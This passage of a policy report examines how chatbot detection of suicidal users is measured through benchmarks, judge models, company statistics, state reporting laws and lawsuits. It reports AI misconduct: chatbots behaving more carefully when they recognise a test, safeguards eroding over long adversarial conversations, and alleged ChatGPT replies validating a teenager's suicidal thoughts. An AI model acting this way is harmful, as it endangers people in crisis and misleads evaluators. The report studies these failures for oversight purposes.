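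To calibrate the judge, six clinicians rated 151 conversations, with at least three ratings for each. GPT-4o, the judge model, agreed with the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of 6,751 items, while pairs of clinicians agreed with each other on 89.4%. Agreement was lowest on how severe a suicide risk was, where the judge matched the consensus 77.5% of the time and pairs of clinicians agreed 65.7% of the time. This lower agreement makes it harder to verify compliance with laws that require escalation in severe cases.

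The combined score for judging and exploring risk ranged from 52.4 to 96.1 out of 100, with Claude Fable 5 at the top. Almost all the variation came from exploration, which covers whether the model asked about matters such as immediate danger, past attempts and sources of support. Exploration scores averaged 79.9, compared with 99.8 for clinical judgement, which includes recognising the risk. A combined score of 95 therefore does not mean a model detects 95% of people at risk.

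Changing only a model's instructions sometimes had a large effect on its score. Instructions to act as a warm source of emotional support raised the score of the lowest-scoring model, IBM's Granite 4.0 H Micro, from 52.4 to 70.3, but lowered that of one configuration of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super from 88.8 to 82.7. Increasing reasoning lowered the score in 21 of 30 comparisons. An operator that changes either setting needs to test its own configuration instead of citing the model's published score.

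VERA-MH publishes its profiles, so a company could train a chatbot to do well on them. K-Bench withholds its test cases, the schedule by which users reveal information, and the judge's detailed instructions. This prevents outsiders from checking whether the cases fit a statute's definition of a suicidal expression, but a regulator could inspect the cases confidentially before accepting a score.

Vowels and colleagues also compared the simulated users' language with 50 real conversations between people and a chatbot named Amanda, and found substantial overlap. But the studies that supplied these conversations had excluded anyone at risk, so the comparison shows that K-Bench does reasonably well at imitating users who are not in crisis, but does not test how well it imitates users who are in crisis.

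### What judge errors do to a result

Two other tests show how much the evidence for judge models varies. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users with vulnerabilities such as depression, psychosis and mania. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) used 960 conversations to test six live products, including the companion apps Character.AI and Replika.

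| Study | Agreement between judge and clinicians | Agreement between clinicians | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley and colleagues | 0.77 to 0.82 (with the majority) | 0.77 | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Vowels and colleagues | 94.2% (with the consensus) | 89.4% | Identical answers |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 0.49 (with individuals) | 0.41 | Correlation |
| Liao and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Experts reviewed the rubric's definitions only |

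The rows are not directly comparable. K-Bench's percentages include agreement by chance. Its judge matched the clinicians on every item about clinical judgement, but models almost always get full marks on those items, so a judge that gave every model full marks would probably also have matched the clinicians well.

A judge that agrees with the clinicians' consensus more than the clinicians agree with one another isn't necessarily better than a clinician. A consensus removes some individual errors, so any competent rater would tend to agree with it more than with a single colleague. When Bentley and colleagues added GPT-4o to the group of clinicians as another rater, agreement in the group was 0.76, almost the same as without it, so the judge was about as consistent with the clinicians as they were with one another.

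This level of judge accuracy is good enough for comparing chatbots but is a problem for proving a very low miss rate. If a judge catches only 77% of failures, a test of 299 true cases in which it reports none shows a miss rate below about 1.3%, instead of the 1% it would show if the judge caught every failure. Showing a rate below 1% with this judge would take 388 cases.

False reports of misses matter even more. GPT-4o gave the worst rating in about 6% of the comparisons in which a clinician had given one of the two better ratings. If it made errors at that rate when checking for misses, it would report about 18 misses in 299 conversations with a chatbot that missed nothing. Clinicians would have to review every miss the judge reported and a sample of the conversations it passed.

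### A coverage grid

A chatbot can perform well on average and still regularly miss users in a particular group. To look for such groups, an evaluator can divide the test into cells, one for each combination of user characteristics. Three risk levels, three disclosure styles, five languages and two age groups make 90 cells. Showing a miss rate below 1% in every cell takes 299 true cases per cell without a miss, or 26,910 in total.

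Simulation makes a test of this size affordable. Belli and colleagues estimate that evaluating one provider's chatbot with 200 conversations costs about $220. At that rate, 26,910 conversations would cost roughly $30,000. It would be harder to write enough different profiles and to have clinicians check that each conversation belongs in its cell. Many profiles are needed because repeating a few of them many times doesn't produce independent cases.

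Testing each cell separately matters because a chatbot can meet an overall standard while failing badly in one cell. If it missed half of the users in one cell and nobody in the other 89, its overall miss rate would be 0.56%, which would meet a 1% standard. But a rule that allowed no misses in any cell would be far too strict, because a chatbot would need a true miss rate of about 1 in 39,000 to have an even chance of completing all 26,910 cases without a miss. A workable rule would allow some misses in each cell and require a retest with new cases wherever the result looked poor.

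Varying conversation length (short or long), memory (on or off), setting (fictional or ordinary) and medium (voice or text) would multiply the grid's cells by 16, to 1,440. At 299 cases per cell, the test would need 430,560 conversations. Evaluators therefore have to concentrate on the combinations where detection is most likely to fail, but the evidence for identifying them is uneven.

### Evidence on severity, age and language

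Liao and colleagues found that several chatbot products were worse at recognising suicide risk when it was more severe, even though the user stated it more plainly. Their simulated users were either thinking about suicide or explicitly planning it, and a judge decided whether the chatbot's replies matched the seriousness of the risk.

| Product | Risk fully recognised, suicidal thoughts | Risk fully recognised, planning |
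|---|---|---|
| Character.AI (range for three characters) | 62–88% | 17–28% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% |

Part of the decline may come from the scoring. A conversation counted as fully recognised if the chatbot recognised the risk in at least 60% of the turns where it was present. But missing a single turn about planning or acting reduced the result to partial recognition, which mostly affects the planning conversations. Partial recognition rose as full recognition fell, so these figures are not miss rates. They suggest that chatbots often underestimate a severe risk they have partly recognised.

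Whether a chatbot recognised the risk was also a poor guide to how it behaved. Grok 4.3 fully recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations, yet 82.5% of its conversations contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour. The companion apps made far fewer crisis referrals than the general assistants. Liao and colleagues tested the public products instead of using a developer interface, so their results are closer to what users experience than those of VERA-MH or K-Bench, which cannot detect a crisis banner or a human reviewer.

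There is much less evidence about age. The VERA-MH validation had no users under 18. Liao and colleagues included a teenage boy and a teenage girl among their six simulated people, but two characters are too few to show how detection varies with age. This is a serious gap because several laws give minors extra protection.

More researchers have studied language, though mostly by asking models to label text. *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026) tested how well models judged the severity of depression in four languages. The small model DeepSeek-R1-8B was right 98.2% of the time in English but 67.2% in Hindi and 63.3% in Bengali. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy varied much less but was also highest in English. Judging depression severity is a different task from suicide detection, but such a large drop is reason enough to test each language separately.

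Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, tested the detection of suicidal thoughts in social media posts in four languages. With its best-performing type of instructions, GPT-4o had F1 scores of 0.91 in Thai, 0.94 in Portuguese, 0.89 in Arabic and 0.84 in Spanish. The posts and labels came from different researchers, so these differences don't show that Spanish is harder than Portuguese. When Raihan and colleagues machine-translated the posts into English and back, all four scores fell by 0.07. An operator that machine-translates an English test may therefore be measuring the translation as well as the chatbot. Belli and colleagues advise against automated translation partly because indirect ways of talking about suicide differ between languages.

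Translating users' words into English may still work for some detectors. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) found that translation could preserve performance on calls in Levantine Arabic. The same study shows why a language test has to report sensitivity. One model labelled every call as at-risk, which gave it a sensitivity of 100%, an accuracy of 52% and a macro-F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for cases and non-cases) of 34%. A model that labelled no call as at-risk would have missed everyone at risk, yet its macro-F1 would have been almost the same, at about 32%.

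### Long conversations

According to the primer *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that safeguards are harder to maintain over a long conversation than in response to one message. Experiments support this, although most measure something other than missed suicidal expressions.

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open-weight models with a simulated user who kept pressing for unsafe medical advice or information about weapons. They counted the messages from both sides after the opening request.

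| Position in the conversation | Share of replies that were safe |
|---|---|
| First reply | 85–100% |
| 11th message | 38–61% |
| 101st message | 15–44% |

Later in the conversation, the user's messages became less openly harmful, but the models' replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions remain in the text the model reads and make further concessions more likely. The user was hostile and never expressed suicidal thoughts, so the figures can't be used as detection rates for people in distress.

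In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) simulated psychiatric patients in conversations of up to 20 turns. They checked whether the AI overstepped boundaries, for example by promising that the user would definitely be fine. When the simulated patient followed a fixed plan, the first breach came at turn 9.2 on average. Breaches were more common in Chinese than in English. A test that stopped after three or four turns would have missed many of these failures.

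*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the statutes' escalation duties. It reports on 2,550 conversations with 17 chatbots, in which the user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined each suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. The first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of conversations, so a single-message test would have found almost no difference between the chatbots. Their later replies differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten refusals.

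A chatbot that keeps recommending help is not always better than one that stops. Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely asked whether the user was safe after the user changed the subject, whereas the Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Nepal and colleagues say that nobody has established how persistent a chatbot should be. Declining a referral doesn't by itself trigger Oregon's escalation duty, so a compliance test would have to include renewed suicidal expressions and specify how the chatbot should respond.

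None of these studies isolated the effect of conversation length on detection, which an evaluator could do by inserting the same suicidal expression at the start of a conversation, after 20 harmless turns and after 200. Their conversations were also short compared with real relationships with chatbots, including the months of use at issue in the Raine case, a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

VERA-MH deliberately does not test memory across sessions. The effect of fiction is hard to separate from other causes. Character.AI's characters performed poorly, but they run on a different model from the general assistants, and the primer's example of role-play weakening a chatbot's safeguards is one writer's personal account. Voice also needs its own comparison, because transcription errors could hide an expression that the same detector would catch in text.

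### Why red teaming gives examples instead of rates

Weilnhammer and colleagues' test is a form of automated red teaming. The simulated user had instructions to stay in character while steering the chatbot towards a failure. Each conversation ended when the simulated user's model flagged a failure, or after ten turns. Concerning behaviour became more common as conversations went on, partly because the simulated user was steering the chatbot towards it.

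The share of such conversations that end in failure depends on the tester's skill and persistence. When Cheng and colleagues let the simulated patient adapt to each reply, the same chatbots' first breach came at turn 4.6 on average, instead of turn 9.2. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.0 for concerning behaviour, the lowest possible score, when Anthropic models played the user and the judge, and 1.9 when an OpenAI model played both.

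A red team that finds 30 misses in 100 attempts has not shown that the chatbot misses 30% of people in crisis. The true rate could be much lower if few users write as the testers did, or higher if the testers never tried the indirect language that real users prefer. To estimate the true rate, the evaluator would need to know how often each kind of conversation occurs in actual use.

Examples are still valuable evidence. One reproducible miss disproves a claim that the chatbot always detects an explicit expression. If courts read New York's second law strictly, one harmful output to a minor could be enough to show a violation. Checking compliance with a rule that tolerates a small miss rate also requires a representative sample.

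### Estimating the failures nobody has found

When testers keep finding new kinds of failure, there are probably more to find. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, makes this precise. It estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new type:

chance of a new type = number of types seen exactly once / total number of failures

Suppose evaluators run 10,000 simulated conversations and find 200 misses. They sort the misses by cause, such as a particular slang term or a disclosure in the middle of a story, and find 40 causes, 12 of which occurred only once. The chance that the next miss will have a new cause is about 12/200, or 6%. Since 2% of conversations produced a miss, roughly 0.12% of conversations would contain a miss with a new cause.

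Ecologists use a related formula, the Chao1 estimator, to estimate how many species a survey has missed. It squares the number of types seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice. If 12 types occurred once and 6 occurred twice, the estimate is 12² / (2 × 6) = 12 undiscovered types beyond the 40 known ones. This is best treated as a minimum, because the data contain little information about very rare types.

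Both formulas assume that the evaluators keep drawing conversations at random from the same source. Red teamers instead pursue promising weaknesses and change tactics when they succeed. A red team that stops finding new types may only have run out of ideas. The results also depend on how finely the evaluators divide the types, so they should write the sorting rules before they start. No formula can reveal failures specific to Bengali if every simulated user writes in English.

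### When a model recognises the test

A chatbot may behave more carefully if it detects that a conversation is a test. Simulated users offer plenty of clues, such as repetitive phrasing or a crisis that develops too neatly. Training on similar tests could be enough to make the model associate those clues with a particular kind of reply, even if it has no intention to deceive.

Suppose a chatbot recognises 60% of test conversations as tests and never misses a case in them, but misses 5% of cases in the rest. Its measured miss rate is 2%, but if real conversations never resemble tests, its miss rate in use is 5%. A perfect score on 299 cases would also be misleading, because only about 120 of them would reflect ordinary behaviour, enough to show a miss rate below about 2.5% but not below 1%.

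Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot recognised the audit. Their clinicians rated only 1% of the exchanges as clearly artificial. But a chatbot can respond to a clue without mentioning it, and all nine tested models date from 2025 or earlier. The finding is therefore weak evidence about the models operators use now.

Evaluators can look for the problem by comparing results on the most and least realistic conversations. If a chatbot detects 99% of cases in the artificial ones and 90% in the realistic ones, even though users express risk equally clearly in both, the overall score is probably too high. Evaluators can also train a separate program to distinguish simulated users from real ones. If the program does this easily, the chatbot probably could too.

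An operator that relies on simulated tests should therefore claim only that its chatbot reached a certain detection rate in those tests. To extend the claim to actual users, the operator would have to show that the chatbot performs similarly on real conversations, which clinicians can label and the same judge model can score.

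## Company measurements, statutory reports and lawsuits

Operators have the real conversations that simulated tests imitate, but they have published little about how well they detect suicidal users in those conversations. Most of the public evidence comes from the companies' own posts and from lawsuits. Annual reports required by statute will add to this evidence from July 2027.

### OpenAI's estimates from live use

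In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 800 million the same month, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

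The 0.15% figure for weekly users counts only people who gave explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes hints and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The statutes cover anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts, so they probably protect more than 0.15% of weekly users.

The choice of unit also affects how good a detector looks. The detector from the earlier example, with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, would have a positive predictive value of 12.5% at a base rate of 0.15%, but only 4.5% at 0.05%. An operator that uses one of OpenAI's base rates to interpret its own alarms therefore has to count in the same unit.

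OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, partly because small differences in measurement matter a great deal when cases are so rare. A company that knows its detector's error rates can correct for them:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 80% flags 0.15% of users. The true share is about 0.18% if the detector's specificity is 99.99%, but only about 0.06% if it is 99.9%, because most of the flagged users are then false alarms. OpenAI says in a footnote that it accepts some false alarms to detect a useful share of cases. It doesn't publish its system's sensitivity or specificity, or say whether it corrected its estimates for false alarms and missed cases.

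### OpenAI's compliance rates

OpenAI's other figures concern how ChatGPT responds. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. It then tested the new model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Automated graders rated 91% of its responses as compliant with OpenAI's desired behaviour, compared with 77% for the August version of GPT-5. Clinicians who reviewed 630 responses found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI estimated that the share of responses in live traffic that did not fully comply had fallen by 65%.

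OpenAI chose test conversations on which its models were likely to fail, so that later improvements would show up in the score. The 9% failure rate on the automated test is therefore not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use. The 65% reduction does come from ordinary use, but OpenAI gives no starting rate, so the rate could have fallen from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. If each of the 1.2 million users received one response, a 7% rate would leave 84,000 people a week with an inadequate answer, and a 0.7% rate would leave 8,400.

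"Desired behaviour" also covers much more than the statutes do. OpenAI grades responses against its own guides, so a reply could give the right hotline number and still fail because it was cold or encouraged the user to rely on the chatbot. The clinicians who scored responses agreed on only 71% to 77% of them, so they disagreed about far more responses than the 9% that the automated graders failed. A different group of clinicians might have produced a noticeably different compliance rate from the same responses.

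OpenAI also reports over 95% "reliability" in long conversations it selected as likely to go wrong. This is relevant to the worry that safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, but OpenAI does not define reliability or say how many conversations it used.

### Anthropic's classifier and response rates

In December 2025, Anthropic described its safeguards for the chatbot Claude in *Protecting the well-being of our users*. On Claude.ai, the consumer product, a classifier scans active conversations for signs that a user might need support. When it flags a conversation, a banner offers a helpline, a chat with a trained professional or resources for the user's country. ThroughLine, a company that maintains a network of crisis services in more than 170 countries, supplies the contacts.

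The classifier flags possible suicidal thoughts and also fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. A banner beside a short story about suicide is therefore what Anthropic intended, but a regulator who counted only users at risk would call it a false alarm. There is good reason to flag fiction, since some people disclose their own thoughts through it, but these flags would count against Anthropic under a measure such as Colorado's referral accuracy. Anthropic doesn't publish the classifier's sensitivity, its false-alarm rate or how often the banner appears.

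Anthropic's published percentages come from tests of the model itself, without the banner or the standing instructions that Claude receives on Claude.ai. On single invented messages showing clear risk, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time, compared with 97.2% for the earlier Opus 4.1. In invented conversations with several turns, the rates were 86% for Opus 4.5, 78% for the smaller Sonnet 4.5 and 56% for Opus 4.1. Opus 4.5 failed about ten times as often in these conversations as on single messages. The longer test also checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions and avoided being overbearing, which may explain part of the gap.

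Anthropic's third test used real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had shared through the feedback button. Older Claude models had sometimes handled these conversations badly. The newer models had to continue them from the middle, treating the earlier replies as their own. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.1 36%. Anthropic notes that this measures whether a model can recover from an earlier model's mistakes, not how it would have handled the conversation from the start.

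| Company and result | What the company counted | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 0.15% show explicit signs of planning or intent | Users active in a week | OpenAI's detection system |
| OpenAI: 0.05% show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | Messages in live use | OpenAI's detection system |
| OpenAI: 65% fall in non-compliance | Responses in live use, number not given | Not stated |
| OpenAI: 91% compliant | Responses in more than 1,000 difficult test conversations | Automated graders |
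| OpenAI: 52% fewer undesired answers | 630 responses in difficult conversations | Clinicians |
| Anthropic: 98.6% appropriate | Replies to invented single messages, number not given | Not stated |
| Anthropic: 86% appropriate | Invented longer conversations, number not given | Not stated |
| Anthropic: 91% appropriate | Real conversations that users shared, number not given | Not stated |

Neither company reports checking unflagged conversations for cases its system missed. This affects OpenAI's live figures most, because the company has to find a conversation before it can grade the response. If its detection system and ChatGPT both miss the same indirect hints, conversations containing those hints are left out of the calculation, and the reported compliance rate is too high. The audit of Ash by Stamatis and colleagues did include a random sample, but it contained only six true cases.

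Operators learn about some misses from sources other than automated detection. In its published crisis protocol, Anthropic describes internal procedures for concerns that reach it in other ways, such as user reports or third-party referrals. Staff assess how specific and imminent the risk is, using what the company calls evidence-based methods. These reports can reveal particular weaknesses in the classifier, but operators can't calculate a miss rate from them because most people whom a chatbot overlooks probably never report it.

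All of these company figures also describe models from 2025, which both companies have since replaced.

### California's count of referrals

Starting July 1, 2027, SB 243 requires each operator to report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals it issued in the preceding calendar year. The report must also describe the operator's protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation. The Office must post data from the reports on its website. The first reports will cover 2026, so operators need records going back to the day the law took effect.

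The number of referrals reveals very little about detection. Consider two invented operators that both report 1,000 referrals:

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| True cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True cases that received a referral | 950 | 200 |
| Other conversations that received a referral | 50 | 800 |
| Referrals in the annual report | 1,000 | 1,000 |
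| Sensitivity | 95% | 20% |

Two operators could report the same number of referrals even if one detects almost everyone who expresses suicidal thoughts, while the other misses four out of five and sends most of its referrals to people who don't need them. The count also doesn't show how many conversations there were, since 1,000 referrals could come from 10,000 conversations or from 100 million.

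Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If an operator's count doubles, the operator may have improved its detector, gained users, or lowered the cut-off and sent more unnecessary referrals. A fall could mean that fewer users were in crisis or that a software update broke the detector.

Operators may count referrals differently. The statute refers to the number of times an operator "has issued" a referral notification, so a chatbot that repeats a hotline number in ten consecutive replies would seem to have issued ten, and the operators with the largest totals may be those whose chatbots repeat themselves most. If a classifier shows a banner just as the model gives a number in its reply, the operator could count one referral or two. A permanent link to a crisis line at the bottom of the screen might add millions of referrals or none.

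An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required operators to report two other counts, the number of times they detected suicidal ideation and the number of times the chatbot itself brought up suicide. Legislators removed both, along with a requirement for independent audits. The number of detections would have been useful beside the number of referrals. If an operator counted both in the same unit and reported 1,000 detections and 700 referrals, it would have had to explain the other 300 cases. Neither of the removed counts would have included misses, since an operator can't count expressions of suicidal ideation that its system didn't detect.

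The final text also makes it awkward for a careful operator to volunteer more, because the report "shall include only the information listed", and the list does not include the total number of conversations or error rates. An operator could argue that test results belong in the description of its detection protocol. It could also publish them on its own website, where SB 243 already requires it to give details of the protocol. The reporting section does not require an operator to disclose how many cases it missed, although the law allows it to measure this.

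The reports will also leave out products that fall outside the legal definition of a companion chatbot. California, for example, exempts certain customer service bots, video game characters and voice assistants. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies have tried to shape state chatbot laws to exempt some of their key products. If the companies succeed, a low referral count could partly reflect which of a company's products the law covers.

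### Colorado's draft metrics

In its August 2026 draft rules, the Colorado Department of Law proposed how the state would use its power to demand metrics on "efficacy and reliability". Each operator would report which of five size tiers it falls in, from fewer than 500,000 monthly users to more than 10 million. Along with its number of referrals, it would report the total number of conversations in the same period and its referral accuracy.

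These figures would distinguish the two invented operators, since Operator A would report a referral accuracy of 95% and Operator B 20%. The number of conversations alone wouldn't be enough, because both issued one referral per 1,000 conversations.

They would not identify an operator that misses most of its true cases but rarely raises a false alarm. Suppose Operator C also has 1,000,000 conversations and issues 1,000 referrals, 950 of them correct, but 5,000 of its conversations are true cases. Its sensitivity is 19%, yet its Colorado figures are identical to those of Operator A. Multiplying referrals by referral accuracy and dividing by the number of conversations gives only a product:

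(referrals × referral accuracy) / conversations = sensitivity × base rate

For Operator A, this is 95% of 0.1%, and for Operator C it is 19% of 0.5%, both of which equal 0.095%. The Department would need to know each operator's base rate to tell the two apart. Using another company's estimate would be risky, because a companion app for lonely people probably has a higher base rate than an assistant used mostly for work. Each operator would have to estimate its own base rate, which means looking for true cases among its unflagged conversations.

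The formula also assumes at most one referral per conversation. An operator that issues several in the same conversation would appear to detect more people than it does, so the final rules would need to define how to count repeated referrals.

The draft would fill part of this gap by requiring operators to report on failures to detect, but it lets them choose their own metrics. They would have to report those metrics over time and describe how they check that the protocol still works after the service changes. One operator could report sensitivity with a confidence interval, and another could report the average time between a flag and a referral. Both might satisfy the wording, although the second metric would give no information about missed users.

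The Department was more specific about age estimation. Operators would report how many users they first took for adults and later found to be minors, and how many they first took for minors and later found to be adults. The first number counts misses and the second counts false alarms, but only those the operator eventually discovered. For sexual content shown to minors, operators would also separate the cases other people reported from those they found themselves. Operators could easily collect a similar count for suicide risk, of users whom a parent or friend reported after the detector missed them. This would reveal some misses without anyone reading randomly chosen conversations.

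Another provision, which could be more useful than the metrics, would let the Department ask an operator for documents, records "or a demonstration sufficient to verify any element of the submission". The operator would have 30 days to comply. Investigators could ask how an operator calculated its referral accuracy, or have it run a set of test messages through the live product. But the power covers only what an operator has submitted, so if an operator never calculated its sensitivity, the Department would have no figure to verify.

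The draft would also let operators reuse a report prepared for another state and add anything missing in an appendix. An operator could send Colorado its California report, with the number of conversations and the error metrics in the appendix. California would post the referral count online without the information needed to interpret it, which would go to Colorado's Attorney General, subject to the statute's protection for trade secrets.

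The August draft's timetable appears to contain a mistake, because it requires the first report by July 1, 2027, but has that report cover all of calendar year 2027. In late October, consumer and business groups both objected to the revised draft. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, and two other consumer organisations urged stronger rules, while Crenshaw, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

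### Privacy limits on checking

In the worked example, reviewers would read about 20,000 private, unflagged conversations for every miss they found. Nearly all of these users would have given no sign of suicide risk, and many would have written about their health, relationships or work. An operator therefore has a genuine privacy reason to limit such checks, as well as a commercial reason to avoid learning how many users it misses.

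Under the reporting provisions, an operator could have clinicians label a sample of conversations internally and report only the totals. SB 243 bars identifiers and personal information from the annual report, and Colorado's draft requires aggregate figures with no user identifiers, but these rules apply to what an operator sends to the state, not to what its own reviewers read. Other privacy laws and the operator's promises to its users may still restrict internal review. An outside auditor who wants to check the labels would also need access to the conversations.

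One solution is to test only on conversations that users have chosen to share, as Anthropic did in its test with real conversations. But these users may differ from everyone else. Suppose 10% of users allow reviewers to read their conversations, and the detector catches 95% of true cases among them but 85% among the rest, who write more guardedly. If true cases are equally common in both groups, the operator would measure a sensitivity of 95% when the real figure is 86%. A larger sample of willing users would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 86%.

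Reviewers can also remove names, addresses and other identifying details before they read. This protects users, but it can make the conversations harder to judge. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know the user's country can't tell whether the chatbot gave a hotline number that works there. A language model could read the conversations first and pass only suspicious ones to people. People then wouldn't read most users' conversations, but they also wouldn't see any misses that the model overlooked.

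If an operator deletes conversations after a few weeks, users are better protected if someone breaks into the company's systems, but nobody can relabel the conversations when a regulator questions the figures a year later. The operator could keep a small random sample for longer, with identifying details removed and access limited to reviewers. That would preserve some evidence without storing every user's most private conversations.

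Privacy also makes it hard to find out whether a referral helped. According to Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude*, its crisis support tools receive no information about what a user discussed with Claude or about the user's account. This may make a person in crisis more willing to use a helpline. But the helpline can't tell Anthropic whether a particular user called, so Anthropic can count the banners it shows more easily than the people they help.

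### Raine v. OpenAI

Lawsuits can reveal conversations that would otherwise stay private. The best-known example is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in San Francisco Superior Court in August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him harmful information and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

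According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 with a confidence score above 50% and 23 with a score above 90%. The complaint also alleges that the flags increased from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The family says that despite these flags, OpenAI never ended the conversations or notified his parents.

If those allegations are correct, OpenAI failed to act on what it had detected. A test that measured only detection would have counted Adam Raine's case as a success, because the system flagged him hundreds of times. The response also depends on the operator's chosen cut-off. Based on the alleged scores, an operator that responded only to those above 90% would have acted on 23 of the 377 flagged messages. An operator that looked at each message separately could also have missed the weekly increase, which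 may have been the clearest sign that he was in growing danger.

OpenAI denies that it is responsible for his death. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, it argued that he had broken ChatGPT's terms of use, which forbid minors to use it without a parent's consent, and had got around its safeguards. It also said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

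The alleged flags and the referrals that OpenAI describes are compatible. ChatGPT could have recommended help many times and also given harmful replies in the same conversations. If most of those recommendations named a crisis service, this user alone could have added dozens of referrals to the kind of annual count that SB 243 requires. A high count can therefore include users whom the chatbot repeatedly referred to crisis services but still failed to protect.

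Colorado's August draft would help to expose failures like the one the family alleges. It suggests that an operator report any circumstances in which it detects a risk but neither provides a crisis resource nor involves a human, and explain why. OpenAI says ChatGPT did provide resources, so the dispute would be about escalation. The draft also suggests that operators explain when they send a case to human review and how they treat risks that build up over repeated conversations.

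Adam Raine died before any of the five state laws compared earlier had taken effect, so the case mainly concerns product liability and negligence. A judgment might establish that a company must respond when its own system repeatedly flags a user, but it would not determine what share of users a protocol must detect under SB 243.

KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes a number of lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT drove people to self-harm or suicide. The families' claims against OpenAI were still unresolved in late 2026.

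### What lawsuits can and cannot prove

Authentic chat records from a lawsuit can prove that a particular kind of failure occurs. If a record shows that a user stated a plan to die and the chatbot continued a role-play, the product could fail in this way on that date. Testers can build new cases around that failure. A record can also show where the failure occurred, for example whether the classifier failed to flag the message or flagged it but the system took no action.

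News reports usually contain less of this detail. McQue describes a Colorado girl who started using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. That sequence of events is reason enough to investigate, but investigators would need the conversations and the operator's logs to determine whether a chatbot missed what she wrote, detected it and responded badly, or played no part in her death.

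The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to how often detection fails. A case usually reaches court only if someone suffers serious harm, the family finds the conversations, and a lawyer agrees to take it. People who recover after detection fails rarely sue, and some families never learn that a relative was using a chatbot. Publicity can also increase the number of lawsuits even if the failure rate stays the same or falls.

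The number of lawsuits is only weakly connected to the number of at-risk users a model misses. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A miss rate of 1% would therefore mean 12,000 missed users a week, and a miss rate of 10% would mean 120,000. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in one week of October 2026, state attorneys general filed eight complaints against OpenAI and private plaintiffs filed five. Those thirteen complaints are very few compared with either figure and include many kinds of allegation, so they don't help determine whether the miss rate is closer to 1% or 10%.

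The complaints are not all separate pieces of evidence. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states coordinated their suits, used the same counsel and filed complaints with long identical passages. A failure that all eight describe in the same words may rest on a single set of facts. Suits by different families, by contrast, can reveal different failures. For example, Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports that a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in California in June 2026 over her daughter's suicide. If her daughter's records showed the same fault as another user's, that would be better evidence of a recurring problem than a second complaint about the same user.

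Enforcement could also depend on whether a failure is isolated or part of a pattern. Crenshaw asked Colorado's Attorney General to clarify that "knowing" and "repeated" violations mean systemic or uncorrected noncompliance, not isolated errors. If the Attorney General agreed, one missed user would rarely be enough for a case. Investigators could show such noncompliance without a precise miss rate, either by finding the same fault in several users' records or by showing that the operator knew about a fault and didn't fix it.

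Courts can also order companies to hand over internal documents before trial, in a process called discovery. Plaintiffs could ask for a detector's cut-offs, the results of internal tests and any warnings from staff about users it missed. They might obtain far more than a company would put in an annual report. But a company that has never sampled its unflagged conversations has no miss rate to hand over, and the court would have to order a new study to get one.

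## Studies of false alarms and overcautious responses

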